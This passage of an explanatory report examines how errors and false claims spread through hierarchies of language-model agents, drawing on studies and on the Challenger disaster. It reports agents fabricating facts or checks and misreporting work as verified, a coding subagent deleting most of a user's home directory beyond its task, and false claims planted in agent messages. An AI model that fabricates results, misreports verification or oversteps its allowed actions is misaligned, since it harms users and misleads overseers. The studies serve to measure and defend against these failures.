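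Forwarding the question unaltered would remove the errors that come from restating it. A loads team that had read the town's own question would have had a good chance of seeing that the peak mattered. Wentworth objected that a question in English is already a stand-in for the real question. In software engineering, he wrote, a manager can explain the entire problem without splitting it, and the engineers still often build the wrong thing. So forwarding does not remove errors made when the town first puts its question into words. If the town says "heavy lorries" and means delivery lorries of 20 tonnes, while every team thinks of 40-tonne ones, they can all answer the wrong question despite having read the original.

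Pointers help an agent that already suspects a problem, but the traffic worker was clearly asked for an average and would have had little reason to follow one. Questions about ambiguity are the best answer to Wentworth's point about the top person, because they can reach the one person who knows the intended meaning. But somebody below has to notice that there are two readings. In HCH, copies of the top person would tend to read words as that person does, which should make misreadings rarer than in a firm, although the copies would also miss the ambiguities that the person misses. Redundancy helps only if the teams read the question differently, as the replicas asked for "the load" did.

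Wentworth also objected that if Joe answers every problem with HCH by adding a precaution for the people in it to take, the scheme depends on a long list of precautions that nobody has written down. Joe accepted that there was such a list. He thought the scheme would hardly need people if anyone could write the list out in full, and he was "pretty confident" that a hand-picked team with access to HCH would find suitable precautions within a couple of weeks. Wentworth called this roughly the crux of the disagreement. He argued that watching the scheme run gives no useful feedback unless one already knows the answers, because nobody can tell that the tree is asking the wrong questions if nobody knows the right ones. A team that can't work out the precautions beforehand therefore shouldn't expect to discover them by using HCH.

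That goes too far as a general rule. If one team reports a load of 60 tonnes and another reports 180, anyone can see that something is wrong without knowing the true load. One can also test a tree on questions whose answers are known, but *Lost in Delegation* shows how such a test can mislead. Managers that had to delegate were only about 1 point behind a single agent on the older facts, but 9 points behind on facts the managers didn't know. A test on the older facts alone would have shown little wrong. This supports Wentworth in the case that matters most, since people want to use such trees on unfamiliar questions.

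Wentworth granted that his argument applies equally to a person's own reasoning, which nobody can check from outside either. So the important question is whether delegation adds mistakes that the top person would not have made alone. Joe was much less sure about versions of HCH that people could actually train, because such elaborate precautions would be impractical for them.

### Questions, forms and the original request

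Researchers have tested some of these precautions on language-model agents. *AgentAsk* (2025) describes a small module that asks a targeted question when a message between two agents looks faulty. It checks for four faults, which the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists as data gap, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gap. *AgentAsk* reports that the module brings a team close to the performance of a much larger model at little extra cost. It can't fix errors that begin inside an agent, such as hallucinations. It would also need to check the right message. It could have asked whether "load" in the top agent's brief meant peak or average, but the brief to the traffic worker was no longer ambiguous.

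A worker can also push back when it finds that it can't do what the brief requires. In a case from *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a manager sent a worker to find out from web archives when an article had last changed, but gave it only tools for searching and extracting text. After several failed searches, the worker asked for direct access to the archive. The training method traced the problem to the brief and produced a written correction telling the manager to include a code tool next time. The run still timed out, so the request helped only to train the manager.

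*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends replacing free text with forms. In its example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference. The booking agent receives only a loose message and assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from the head office. A form with fields for the departure airport, date and cabin class would show that this information was missing. The framework also recommends that agents ask for clarification instead of silently resolving ambiguities, and that developers log what each agent inferred as well as what it received. Forms help only with gaps that the designer foresaw. A form for bridge loads would have needed a "peak or average" field, and anyone who thought to add one would probably not have written the ambiguous brief.

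More explicit wording doesn't always help either. Cemri and colleagues describe a user who asked ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, for a word game with a new five-letter word each day. ChatDev wrote a program that used a fixed list of words. When the user explicitly ruled out a fixed list, it used one again and introduced new errors. Changing the system helped more. Clarifying the agents' roles and giving the final say to the agent playing the chief executive raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check of the finished program against the overall objective raised it by 15.6%. The check works like Joe's pointer back to the question, except that it comes after the work. Many tasks still failed after these changes.

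Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of going back to the original request. They cite an incident from July 2026 in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. They compared two defences against such overstepping. In the first, a separate agent reads only the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a rule for each tool: allowed now, allowed after approval, or never allowed. A monitor checks every action against these rules, regardless of the briefs in between. In the second, each manager passes the rules down with its brief and may tighten but not loosen them.

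Going back to the user's original request reduced forbidden actions for all six combinations of models. It blocked at most 3.5% of required actions and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points on average. Passing rules down the chain eliminated forbidden actions, but it blocked up to 54.5% of required actions and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points. The managers couldn't foresee what the agents below them would need, so they made the rules much stricter than the user's limit. Going back to the original request clearly worked better in this comparison, but the experiment automatically approved every action that the monitor referred to the user. In real use, people would make those decisions, and some would approve too much or too little.

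This remedy works better for enforcing limits on actions than for preserving an instruction's meaning. A monitor can apply a rule such as "issue no payments" to each action separately, but an agent can notice that the town needs the peak load only if it understands why the town is asking.

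## How reports lose their doubts on the way up

A report has to be much shorter than the work behind it. A worker may read fifty pages of inspection records and return two sentences. Those sentences nearly always include the answer, because the manager asked for it. But a worker that is trying to be brief can leave out the source of the answer and its own doubts about it, and the report will still look complete.

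### How a guess becomes a fact

In the bridge example, the condition about pier 3 disappeared this way. At each level, the text about the piers became shorter and left the next reader less to check.

| Text | Content about the piers | What its reader could still find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection records | Debris struck pier 3; engineers ordered a test; no result on file | That the test is outstanding |
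| Worker's report | The piers can take heavy lorries if pier 3 passes the test | That a test exists, so its result matters |
| Inspection manager's report | The deck, piers and bearings are fit for heavy lorries | Nothing about a test |
| Top agent's answer | The bridge may reopen | Nothing about the piers |

An unmarked guess is harder to stop than the lost condition, which the inspection manager had seen and could have passed on. Suppose the records contain no test result for pier 3, but cars kept using the bridge after the flood. The piers worker infers that the pier must have passed and writes "probably passed" in its notes. Its report has room for only one line on each pier, so it writes "pier 3: passed its test". That line leaves out the worker's doubt and the reason for it, that the worker inferred the result from traffic.

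The inspection manager can't see the worker's notes, and the line looks the same as one copied from a test certificate, so the manager tells the top agent that the piers are sound. The top agent asks another agent to draw up a timetable for lorry crossings, and that agent assumes the piers are sound and repeats the claim in its own report. The top agent now has two reports that the piers are sound, both based on the same guess.

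If a worker's report leaves out that an answer was a guess, no other agent has that information, and the omission is hard to find afterwards. In the MAST survey, withheld information made up only 0.9% of failures, but an annotator who reads a shortened report may not notice that anything is missing.

### False figures in a chain of four agents

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, traces false figures through a chain of agents that writes financial analyses. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings. An analyst calculates changes and ratios from them, a writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. Each agent after the researcher sees only the previous agent's text, not the filings.

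After the researcher finished, a program altered two or three of its figures for each of 140 questions, 346 figures in all. It changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. In Singh and Pawar's example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is given as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the false figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer finds the reasoning sound and approves it. Singh and Pawar call the four states of the error raw fact, derived, narrative and invisible.

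The study measured how well two detectors could find the false figures in each agent's text. One was the language model GPT-4o, which looked for suspicious claims without being given the correct figures. The other was a simple program that compared numbers with reference values.

| Text checked | GPT-4o without sources | Program with reference values | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
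| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the analyst turned figures into calculations, and fell again when the writer turned calculations into prose. By the end, neither detector found 23.7% of the false figures. Some of these may no longer have been in the text. When Singh and Pawar ran the chain with another model and no checks, 39% of the planted figures were missing from the final text.

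In a further experiment, which produced the paper's main numbers, a program checked the text after each of the first three agents and marked corrections for the next agent. It flagged 75.4% of the planted figures in the researcher's text, 51.7% in the analyst's and 10.7% in the writer's. Subtracting these from 100% gives the "escape probabilities" at the three boundaries.

| Boundary | Planted figures flagged | Escape probability | Flagged, as a share of those still in the text |
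|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 75.4% | 24.6% | about 78% |
| Analyst to writer | 51.7% | 48.3% | about 74% |
| Writer to reviewer | 10.7% | 89.3% | about 43% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that a false figure is almost impossible to recover once it is part of a narrative. The last column, calculated from their data, suggests a less drastic decline. The escape probabilities count every planted figure, including any that earlier corrections had already removed. Only about a quarter of the planted figures were still in the text when the program checked the writer's work, so it could not have flagged 89.3% of them. The check did weaken at that point, though the remaining figures may also have been the hardest to catch.

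Singh and Pawar multiply the probabilities that a false figure escapes each of the three checks, and predict that 10.6% of false figures would survive. But 23.1% of the planted figures passed all three checks, because the later checks mostly flagged figures that the first had already flagged. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the checks fail independently, and these didn't.

The false figures were also easier to study than most real errors, because their correct values were known and nearly all were wrong by a wide margin. Singh and Pawar did not test changes below 5%, which they expect their checks to catch less often. They also tested only a straight chain, and only in finance. More importantly for reports, the researcher agent never expressed doubt about a planted figure such as the $71.2 billion, because a program inserted it afterwards. The experiment measures how a claim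 becomes harder to check as agents rework it, but not how often agents drop a warning.

Managers can't rely on noticing that something looks wrong. In a related test, four models searched the researcher's text for false figures without access to the filings and found 51% to 87% of them. They caught 71% to 98% of the false percentages but only 49% to 86% of the false dollar amounts, because a wrong amount is often still plausible for a large company, just as the 60-tonne load on the bridge was plausible.

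### Doubts that nobody acted on

Wang and colleagues examined failed runs containing errors that agents made themselves. These errors began early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run in the larger of their two collections. Agents then reused the false belief at a median of five points before the failure became visible. Often one agent formed a belief and sent it to another, which acted on it.

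In 25 of the 95 runs, the error began when an agent reported a fact or search result it had never obtained, or a check it had never carried out. Other agents usually accepted the fabrication within a few turns. The failure came a median of 5 steps after a fabrication, compared with 8.5 steps after an agent misread or dropped an observation.

In 41 runs, some agent's input contained evidence against the error, but no agent mentioned it. In another run, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. That false assurance came from the same agent that noted the problem, so the shortening of reports further up the hierarchy did not cause it. In 14 more runs, an agent expressed uncertainty, for instance by writing "please verify", and nobody followed it up.

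Detecting a problem rarely led to a repair. Agents responded in 34 runs, but only four responses removed even part of the error. The new plans usually kept the false belief, so the agents soon ran into the same problem in another form. Returning an agent to a saved earlier state would have been enough to fix the error in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have made the same error again.

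Checks failed for a similar reason. In 44 runs, a check approved something wrong. Some checkers accepted a fabricated fact, some reached the same wrong decision as the worker from the same information, and some approved a correct answer to the wrong task. A checker that reads only the worker's report will probably make such mistakes often, however capable it is.

In 25 of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system with one manager and several specialised agents, a content filter stopped the manager, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labelled these runs blamed an agent other than the manager in 21 of the 25, which shows how hard it is to trace an answer afterwards.

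With hindsight, the language model that annotated the runs may have found the evidence more obvious than the agents could have, but human labels give its judgments some support. In 59% of the runs with such labels, it placed the origin of the error within one step of the step people had marked as decisive.

### Restating a text many times

Agents can also distort a message when their only job is to pass it on. Researchers study this with versions of the telephone game, in which players pass a whispered message down a line.

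In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One text was a news story about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. With Thai as the other language, the story after ten rounds was about a bus that received a $50,000 fine. After fifty rounds the bus had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it, and after a hundred the compensation went to a small car. The number 50,000 stayed the same in every round, but its currency and meaning changed, so a manager that checked only the number would have missed the errors.

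Drift depended on the language. The researchers used another language model to count how many facts each version shared with the original. When the model Llama translated news stories, facts disappeared more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. A second model, Mistral, lost facts faster than Llama in both languages. When the two models took turns at random, the Thai chain did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone.

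No delegation tree has a hundred levels, so the first few rounds matter most. After two rounds, the lorry story was still recognisable, but several slabs had become one, and a car that had been written off was now described as damaged. These changes are small, but the second loses the kind of detail that could decide whether a bridge is safe.

Drift also tends to have a direction. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked the positivity, toxicity, difficulty and length of texts as they passed along a chain of models. Biases too small to matter in one output could grow along the chain and pull texts towards particular end states, depending on the starting text, the instructions and the model. If a model slightly prefers confident or positive wording, passing a report up several levels would probably remove more doubts than it adds.

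Mohamed and colleagues found that they could reduce the drift by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, or by using a stricter prompt that leaves the model less freedom to depart from the text. They consider some distortion unavoidable.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critique of how researchers simulate groups with language models, warns that asking models for accuracy may make them seem better at preserving meaning than they naturally are. It describes a rerun of an earlier telephone experiment in which chains of 15 agents passed on a message under three different instructions: to pass it on as accurately as possible, just to pass it on, or to pass it on as inaccurately as possible. The designer of a delegation tree wants meaning preserved, however, and can ask for accuracy in every brief.

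Each model in these chains saw only the latest version of the text. The agents that Jamshidi and colleagues tested could look back at the original question, which may help explain why their errors shrank instead.

### The space shuttle Challenger

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a human example of reports losing their doubts. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed, and the shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that year that the people who decided to launch didn't know of the engineers' objections or the recent history of the O-rings. The commission thought they were highly unlikely to have launched if they had known all the facts.

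NASA approved launches through a four-level hierarchy. Contractors certified their own parts at Level IV, and project managers reviewed them at Level III. The programme manager was at Level II, and the head of space flight at Level I.

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged this. Thiokol's managers then talked privately for half an hour, and one of them told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Afterward, the company recommended launching. The vice president later testified that they had ended up trying to prove that the motor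 would not work, when normally they had to show that it would.

The disagreement shrank as it went up:

- The engineers gave reasons not to launch, with evidence from earlier flights.
- Thiokol's revised recommendation described the temperature as a concern but the data as inconclusive, and supported the launch.
- At 5 a.m. the Marshall project managers told their centre's director that the issue had been resolved. He was outside the chain that approved launches.
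- The programme manager at Level II heard nothing about it. When the booster manager phoned him late that night, he discussed the weather at sea, where ships would recover the boosters, but not the O-rings.

The booster manager told the Commission that the matter was "clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved". Four senior officials, including the launch director and the heads of Levels I and II, testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director added that he would not have launched if he had known.

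Over the years, launch reviews described O-ring damage in less and less detail. The Level II manager went back through them and found that one gave figures for the damage, a later one referred back to those figures, and the ones after that mentioned only another instance that was "not of concern". The damage also went unreported in the system for passing anomalies to higher levels, because nobody had classed it as an anomaly.

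A label could also hide a doubt written right beside it. According to the Presidential Commission's history, NASA listed the joint as "1R" in 1980, where the R meant that a second O-ring would take over if the first failed. The same entry included a warning that nobody could verify this backup once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum pressure. NASA kept the label for two years. Engineers had called the design unacceptable in memos in 1978 and 1979, and the Commission found no reply to them.

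The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. For the main engines, engineers at Marshall estimated a risk of 1 in 300, and the managers above them claimed 1 in 100,000.

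Feynman also described officials treating a warning as reassurance. On an earlier flight, hot gas had burned one third of the way through the radius of an O-ring. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut through a whole radius, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". But a safety factor is a margin for loads beyond those expected, and the designers had not expected the rings to burn at all, so the officials had drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement.

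The comparison with AI agents has limits. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position partly to accommodate a major customer, and that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves. Feynman suspected that NASA might have exaggerated reliability to secure its funding. A language model can drop a condition without any such motive. But some doubts were lost because of how the reports were structured. An official who read only "1R" or only "not of concern" could not have recovered the doubt behind it.

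### Sources and checks at each handoff

Singh and Pawar tested one remedy, checking figures at each handoff. They ran the financial chain with no checks, with a check of the final text only, and with a check after each agent.

| Result | No checks | Check at the end | Checks after each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted false figures still in the final text | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with none of them | 20 in 100 or fewer (18.6%) | 20.0% | 68.6% |
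| Internal consistency, scored from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the choice of detector. However, no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it found. In the earlier experiment the program still recognised 67% of the planted figures in the final text, so a final check followed by a correction might have done much better. The result is good evidence for checks that the next agent can act on, but weaker evidence that the same check would fail at the end.

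Consistency fell because corrections were often incomplete. In 87 of the 266 cases that the program flagged, the next agent removed the false figure but did not replace it with the right one. Only one of the flagged figures was correct, so false alarms don't explain the drop. Singh and Pawar expect that putting the right value directly into the next agent's input would prevent these omissions, but they haven't tested this.

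The gaps also matter for the tree formula. With three subordinates, errors stay bounded if managers catch and correct more than two thirds of wrong reports. The checks flagged 76.9% of the planted figures at least once, which would put the multiplier R at about 0.7. But the right value reached the final text in only 54% of cases, which would put R at about 1.4. The comparison is very rough, and a missing figure usually does less harm than a false one, but a system that flags errors without repairing them could still let them grow without bound.

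The same experiments roughly indicate how much access to evidence helps. In all four agents' texts, the program with reference values found 12 to 20 percentage points more of the false figures than GPT-4o did without them. Part of this gap comes from comparing two different kinds of detector. The program also had an unfair advantage, because its reference values included the researcher's text from before the figures were altered. A manager would have only the documents that its worker cites.

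Attaching sources to reports is the obvious way to give managers that evidence. Singh and Pawar suggest that citations might prevent the loss, but they did not test reports that carry them. Wang and colleagues used a model to judge which safeguard would have reached each error most directly. Tracking the source of every stored fact ranked first most often, in 20 of 95 runs. Most of these errors were fabrications, which a rule against storing unsourced claims would have stopped. An independent checker that read the unused evidence would have reached errors in 70 runs, more than any other safeguard. These are the model's judgments, and nobody has rerun the tasks with the safeguards in place.

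Each report on the bridge could list its open conditions separately from its conclusion. The piers worker would write "fit for heavy lorries" in one field and "pier 3 must pass its test; no result on file" in another. The inspection manager could summarise the conclusion freely, but would have to copy each open condition or cite the document that settles it. A program could check that no condition had disappeared, without any knowledge of bridges. The designer wouldn't have to foresee what the doubt will be about, as they would with a field for "peak or average".

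If a worker records a guess as a fact, requiring it to name a source can expose the mistake, because a worker that had inferred the result from traffic would have no test certificate to cite. Someone still has to open the sources, though. In 41 of the failed runs, the evidence was already in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. Naming sources also makes reports longer, which uses up the limited context that the hierarchy was meant to save, so a manager with ten subordinates may have to choose which of their sources to read.

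## How the arrangement of agents and the manager's checks change the damage

How far an error spreads depends partly on which agents read one another's work. Suppose three workers study the bridge separately and a final step joins their answers. If two answers contradict each other, no agent can catch it. A manager that reads all three could, but if it has misunderstood the town's question, it passes that mistake on to all three workers.

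Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

- A single agent does the whole task.
- Three independent workers work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Three peers read one another's work over three rounds of debate and try to agree.
- A central manager directs three workers for up to five rounds.
- In a mixture, a manager directs the workers, who can also send each other a few messages.

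The study tested each arrangement with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, covering web research, financial analysis, crafting in the game Minecraft, office work, software repairs and command-line tasks. One model was unavailable for two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Every team had the same prompts, tools and total text budget as the single agent, so its members had to share that budget.

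| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent workers | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Central manager | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Mixture | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

### What the factor of 17.2 measures

Kim and colleagues' widely quoted figure of 17.2 for independent workers measures trace-level error amplification, which they define as the extra computing work that results when coordination between agents fails. They estimate it from the amount of text in the records, or traces, of each run. It doesn't count wrong claims or failed tasks, so it doesn't mean that independent workers made 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent.

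For failed tasks, the paper uses a separate ratio, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which it puts at about 1.1 to 1.3. The completion rates in the table give 1.18 for independent workers and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other teams. Independent workers failed about 18% more often than a single agent.

They also found that the factual error rate was 4.6% higher for independent workers than for a single agent, and 22.7% lower on average for teams with a manager, peers or both. So a central manager reduces factual errors despite having an amplification factor of 4.4, which means the factor must measure something other than wrong claims. By all three measures, some checking seems better than none, but the size of the benefit differs greatly between them.

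The amplification factor also did not predict performance. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that estimates success from the model's ability, the task and measurements of each arrangement. With the other factors held constant, the effect of amplification was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.658). They conclude that coordination overhead explains the differences between arrangements better than the spread of errors does.

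That doesn't show that the spread of errors is harmless. The study has only one amplification value for each arrangement, whatever the model or benchmark, and five values are hardly enough to separate the effect of amplification from the arrangements' other differences. Amplification did seem to hurt more on tasks that a single agent usually completes (p = 0.022), but this effect was not statistically significant after correcting for testing 19 effects at once. The poor result for independent workers isn't evidence against majority voting either, because the final step never compared their answers.

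### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

Averaged over all benchmarks, teams did almost exactly as well as single agents, but the results varied widely. On financial analysis, a central manager raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On Minecraft crafting, independent workers lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%.

The difference came from how well each task divides among agents. For a question about a company, one worker could read the news, another could read the official filings and a third could assess the effect on operations, and the manager combined their findings. In crafting, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A manager split the recipe lookup, the inventory check and the crafting among three workers, but only the crafting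 needed doing, because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The text budget was fixed, so the messages between agents used up space they needed for reasoning. The bridge question is closer to the financial one, since different workers can study the loads, the records and the ground.

Teams also helped less when a single agent already did well. Once a single agent's success rate exceeded about 45%, adding agents helped little or made results worse, which Kim and colleagues consider their most robust finding. Their formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they held back to test it. When they applied it to three newer models, however, it predicted each time that the mixture would do best, and the mixture never did.

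### What a manager catches and what it spreads

A central manager can check the other agents' work. Kim and colleagues found that single agents lost track of an established fact or requirement in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The rate was 24.1% for independent workers and 8.3% for teams with a central manager, which also contradicted themselves less often. Teams that combined a central manager with communication between peers had the most trouble coordinating. Their agents misread messages or clashed over tasks in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% under a central manager alone.

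A good manager does not make up for weak workers, though. When the researchers mixed a strong and a weak model from the same company on web research, teams did 2 to 5 percentage points better with the strong model as the workers than as the manager. Differences that small could be noise on 100 tasks, but they don't support spending less on workers to spend more on the manager.

The drawback of the checkpoint is that a mistake at the manager can reach every agent. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Spark to Fire*, using CrewAI and LangGraph, two software frameworks for building teams with a central manager. They added a false claim to one agent's standing instructions, in the form of a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted an agent as infected if its output repeated or relied on the claim, but not if it rejected the claim.

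| Framework | Infection rate, claim planted at the manager | Infection rate, claim planted at one worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

These managers were clearly hubs, meaning agents on which many others depend for information. The exact ratios, 6 and 10, are less reliable. These frameworks ran with four agents, so a single infected worker would already make up 25% of the team. If the figures are shares of agents, as elsewhere in the paper, the worker that received the claim often did not repeat it, perhaps because the manager never called on it. The claim was also part of an agent's standing instructions, which models tend to obey, so the experiment is closer to a manager given a wrong brief than to one misled by a worker.

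In the bridge tree, a mistake in the top agent's briefs can affect all 12 agents below it. A mistake in the loads manager's briefs affects three workers, and a traffic worker's mistake spreads only if the loads manager accepts it.

Reviewers did not reliably stop the claim either. In a broader test, Xie and colleagues planted the claim at the first agent in six frameworks: two chains, two with a central manager and two made up of peers. In five of the six, every agent ended up infected, even where one had the role of reviewer, and the infection rate in the sixth reached 89%. They call a lasting state in which most agents hold the same wrong claim a false consensus.

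### A model of how a claim spreads

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model like those for infectious diseases. Let s_i(t) be the chance that agent i holds the false claim in round t. Let β be the chance that one message from an agent that holds the claim leads its reader to adopt it, and δ the chance that an agent drops the claim during a round. Then

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [1 − ∏ (1 − β s_j(t))]

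where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first part covers agents that already held the claim and kept it. The second covers agents that did not hold it and adopted it from at least one message. Repetition therefore adds up: with β = 0.37, an agent that reads three others who all hold the claim adopts it with probability 1 − 0.63³, or 75%.

In the model, when only a few agents hold the claim, each round multiplies the spread by about 1 − δ + βρ, so the claim grows if βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how richly the agents are connected. The number of routes a message could take through the team, including routes that return to the same agent, eventually grows by a factor of ρ with each extra step.

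Among five peer agents that all read one another, a route has four choices at every step, so the spectral radius is 4. With a manager and four workers, a route can go from the manager to any worker, but from a worker it can only return to the manager. The number of routes quadruples every two steps, so the spectral radius is 2. In a one-way chain, every route ends at the last agent, so no route is longer than the chain and the spectral radius is 0.

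The researchers fitted β and δ using teams of five agents that ran for five rounds, with 20 trials per arrangement. They planted a random codeword and checked which agents repeated it exactly. The spectral radii in the table follow from the paper's definitions of the networks.

| Arrangement | ρ | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager and four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
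| Peers | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

The condition gives the wrong prediction for the chain. Since βρ is 0 and δ is 0.005, the share of agents with the codeword should not have grown, yet it reached 92%. Xie and colleagues don't discuss this, and the threshold margins they report cover only a team with a manager and a team of peers. When they made some of the chain's links two-way, which can only raise the spectral radius, the share fell to 82%.

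The full formula fits the chain well, but the simplified condition does not. That condition describes what happens over many rounds, when a claim keeps spreading only if it returns to agents that pass it on again. In a chain, a claim needs to pass each agent only once to do its damage. With δ at 0.005, half of the agents would still hold the claim about 140 rounds later, long after the job was over. A delegation tree that runs once is similar. In the bridge example, the misread load went down to a worker and back up to the town without going round a loop.

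The very low values of δ are also partly due to the method. A random codeword is neither true nor false, so agents had no reason to drop it. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues tested, by contrast, later agents corrected many of the false statements they read.

### Checking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues next planted claims in ordinary messages rather than standing instructions. In nearly every combination of framework and task, a bare false claim reached the final product in 12% of runs or fewer. A claim presented as company policy or as an urgent security fix got through in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. The rate was 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI, and at least 98% in LangGraph, although both have a central manager.

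The arrangement of agents therefore can't explain the damage by itself. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) argues that comparisons of whole frameworks can't isolate the effect of hierarchy, because the prompts, roles and tools also differ.

As a defence, the researchers put a program between the agents without changing who talks to whom. It splits every message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It lets through any claim that follows from the confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts them, the program sends the message back to the agent that wrote it, with the evidence, for rewriting. The program has three settings for uncertain claims. The fast setting forwards them with a warning label, the balanced one checks those that come from hubs, and the strict one checks them all.

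| Defence | Final output free of the false claim | Output both usable and free of it | Tokens per such output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Fast | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

These figures are averages over three frameworks, and the fast setting's figure fell to 58% in LangGraph when the claim was presented as company policy. The checks also used a knowledge base that the researchers had built, which probably held the facts the checks needed. A manager facing a new question can't count on having those facts.

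When the program checked claims but did not block or return them, only 3% of final outputs were free of the false claim, about the same as with no defence. A rival guard that replaced any unsafe message with a placeholder for the entire message kept the claim out of 79% of outputs, but only 11% were also usable. More contaminated work built up when the researchers intervened later, with an average of 1.0 round by step 2 and 3.9 rounds by step 6.

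The threshold condition has the opposite fault in the defended teams. In a LangGraph team, the strict setting cut β from 0.42 to 0.04 and the final share of infected agents from 80% to 4%. But the fitted δ was 0, so βρ still exceeded it and the condition predicted growth. The claim spread too slowly to get far before the run ended. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. For short jobs, it seems more useful to reduce the chance that a single message passes on an error.

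### Two levels of agents or more

All of these teams had at most one level of managers. Few researchers have varied depth by itself. Xu and colleagues came closest, and in their tests, agents in deeper trees overstepped the user's limits more often.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) studies depth with a mathematical model whose constants were measured from existing records of agents' work. The model estimates how many separate findings, such as facts from a web page, reach the top agent. The share of findings an agent passes on shrinks as it reads more of them, in proportion to the number read raised to the power −0.34.

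Splitting the work among ten subagents would not reduce the loss from this crowding. If each subagent reads ten findings and the top agent reads their ten summaries, each finding has to survive two readings. Each reading keeps a share of 10^(−0.34), so together they keep 100^(−0.34), the same share that one agent reading all 100 findings would keep.

The extra level also loses findings. A subagent works on what its manager meant 94% of the time, and even a lone finding survives a summary only 57% of the time, so each extra level keeps about 54% of the findings (0.94 × 0.57). Compared with one agent that reads everything, two levels of agents keep 54%, three keep 29% and four keep 15%.

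In exchange, the top agent reads fewer items, so it has fewer chances to absorb a false one that stays with it for the whole job. If each of 100 findings has a 2% chance of being wrong, a single agent that reads them all encounters no errors 13% of the time. According to the model, a top agent that reads ten summaries encounters none 82% of the time. At realistic sizes, two or three levels of agents best balance this protection against the loss of findings. The bridge tree has three levels, with a top agent, managers and workers.

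The 82% figure assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding, which is doubtful. He argues that errors in a subagent's context disappear when the subagent finishes, but its report remains, and under the tree formula for error rates, a wrong report makes the manager's own report wrong unless the manager catches it. If one wrong finding always made a subagent's summary wrong, the top agent would avoid errors only 13% of the time, the same as the single agent, and the extra level would not help. The true figure is probably between 13% and 82%, because a summary that loses nearly half of the true findings should lose some of the false ones too.

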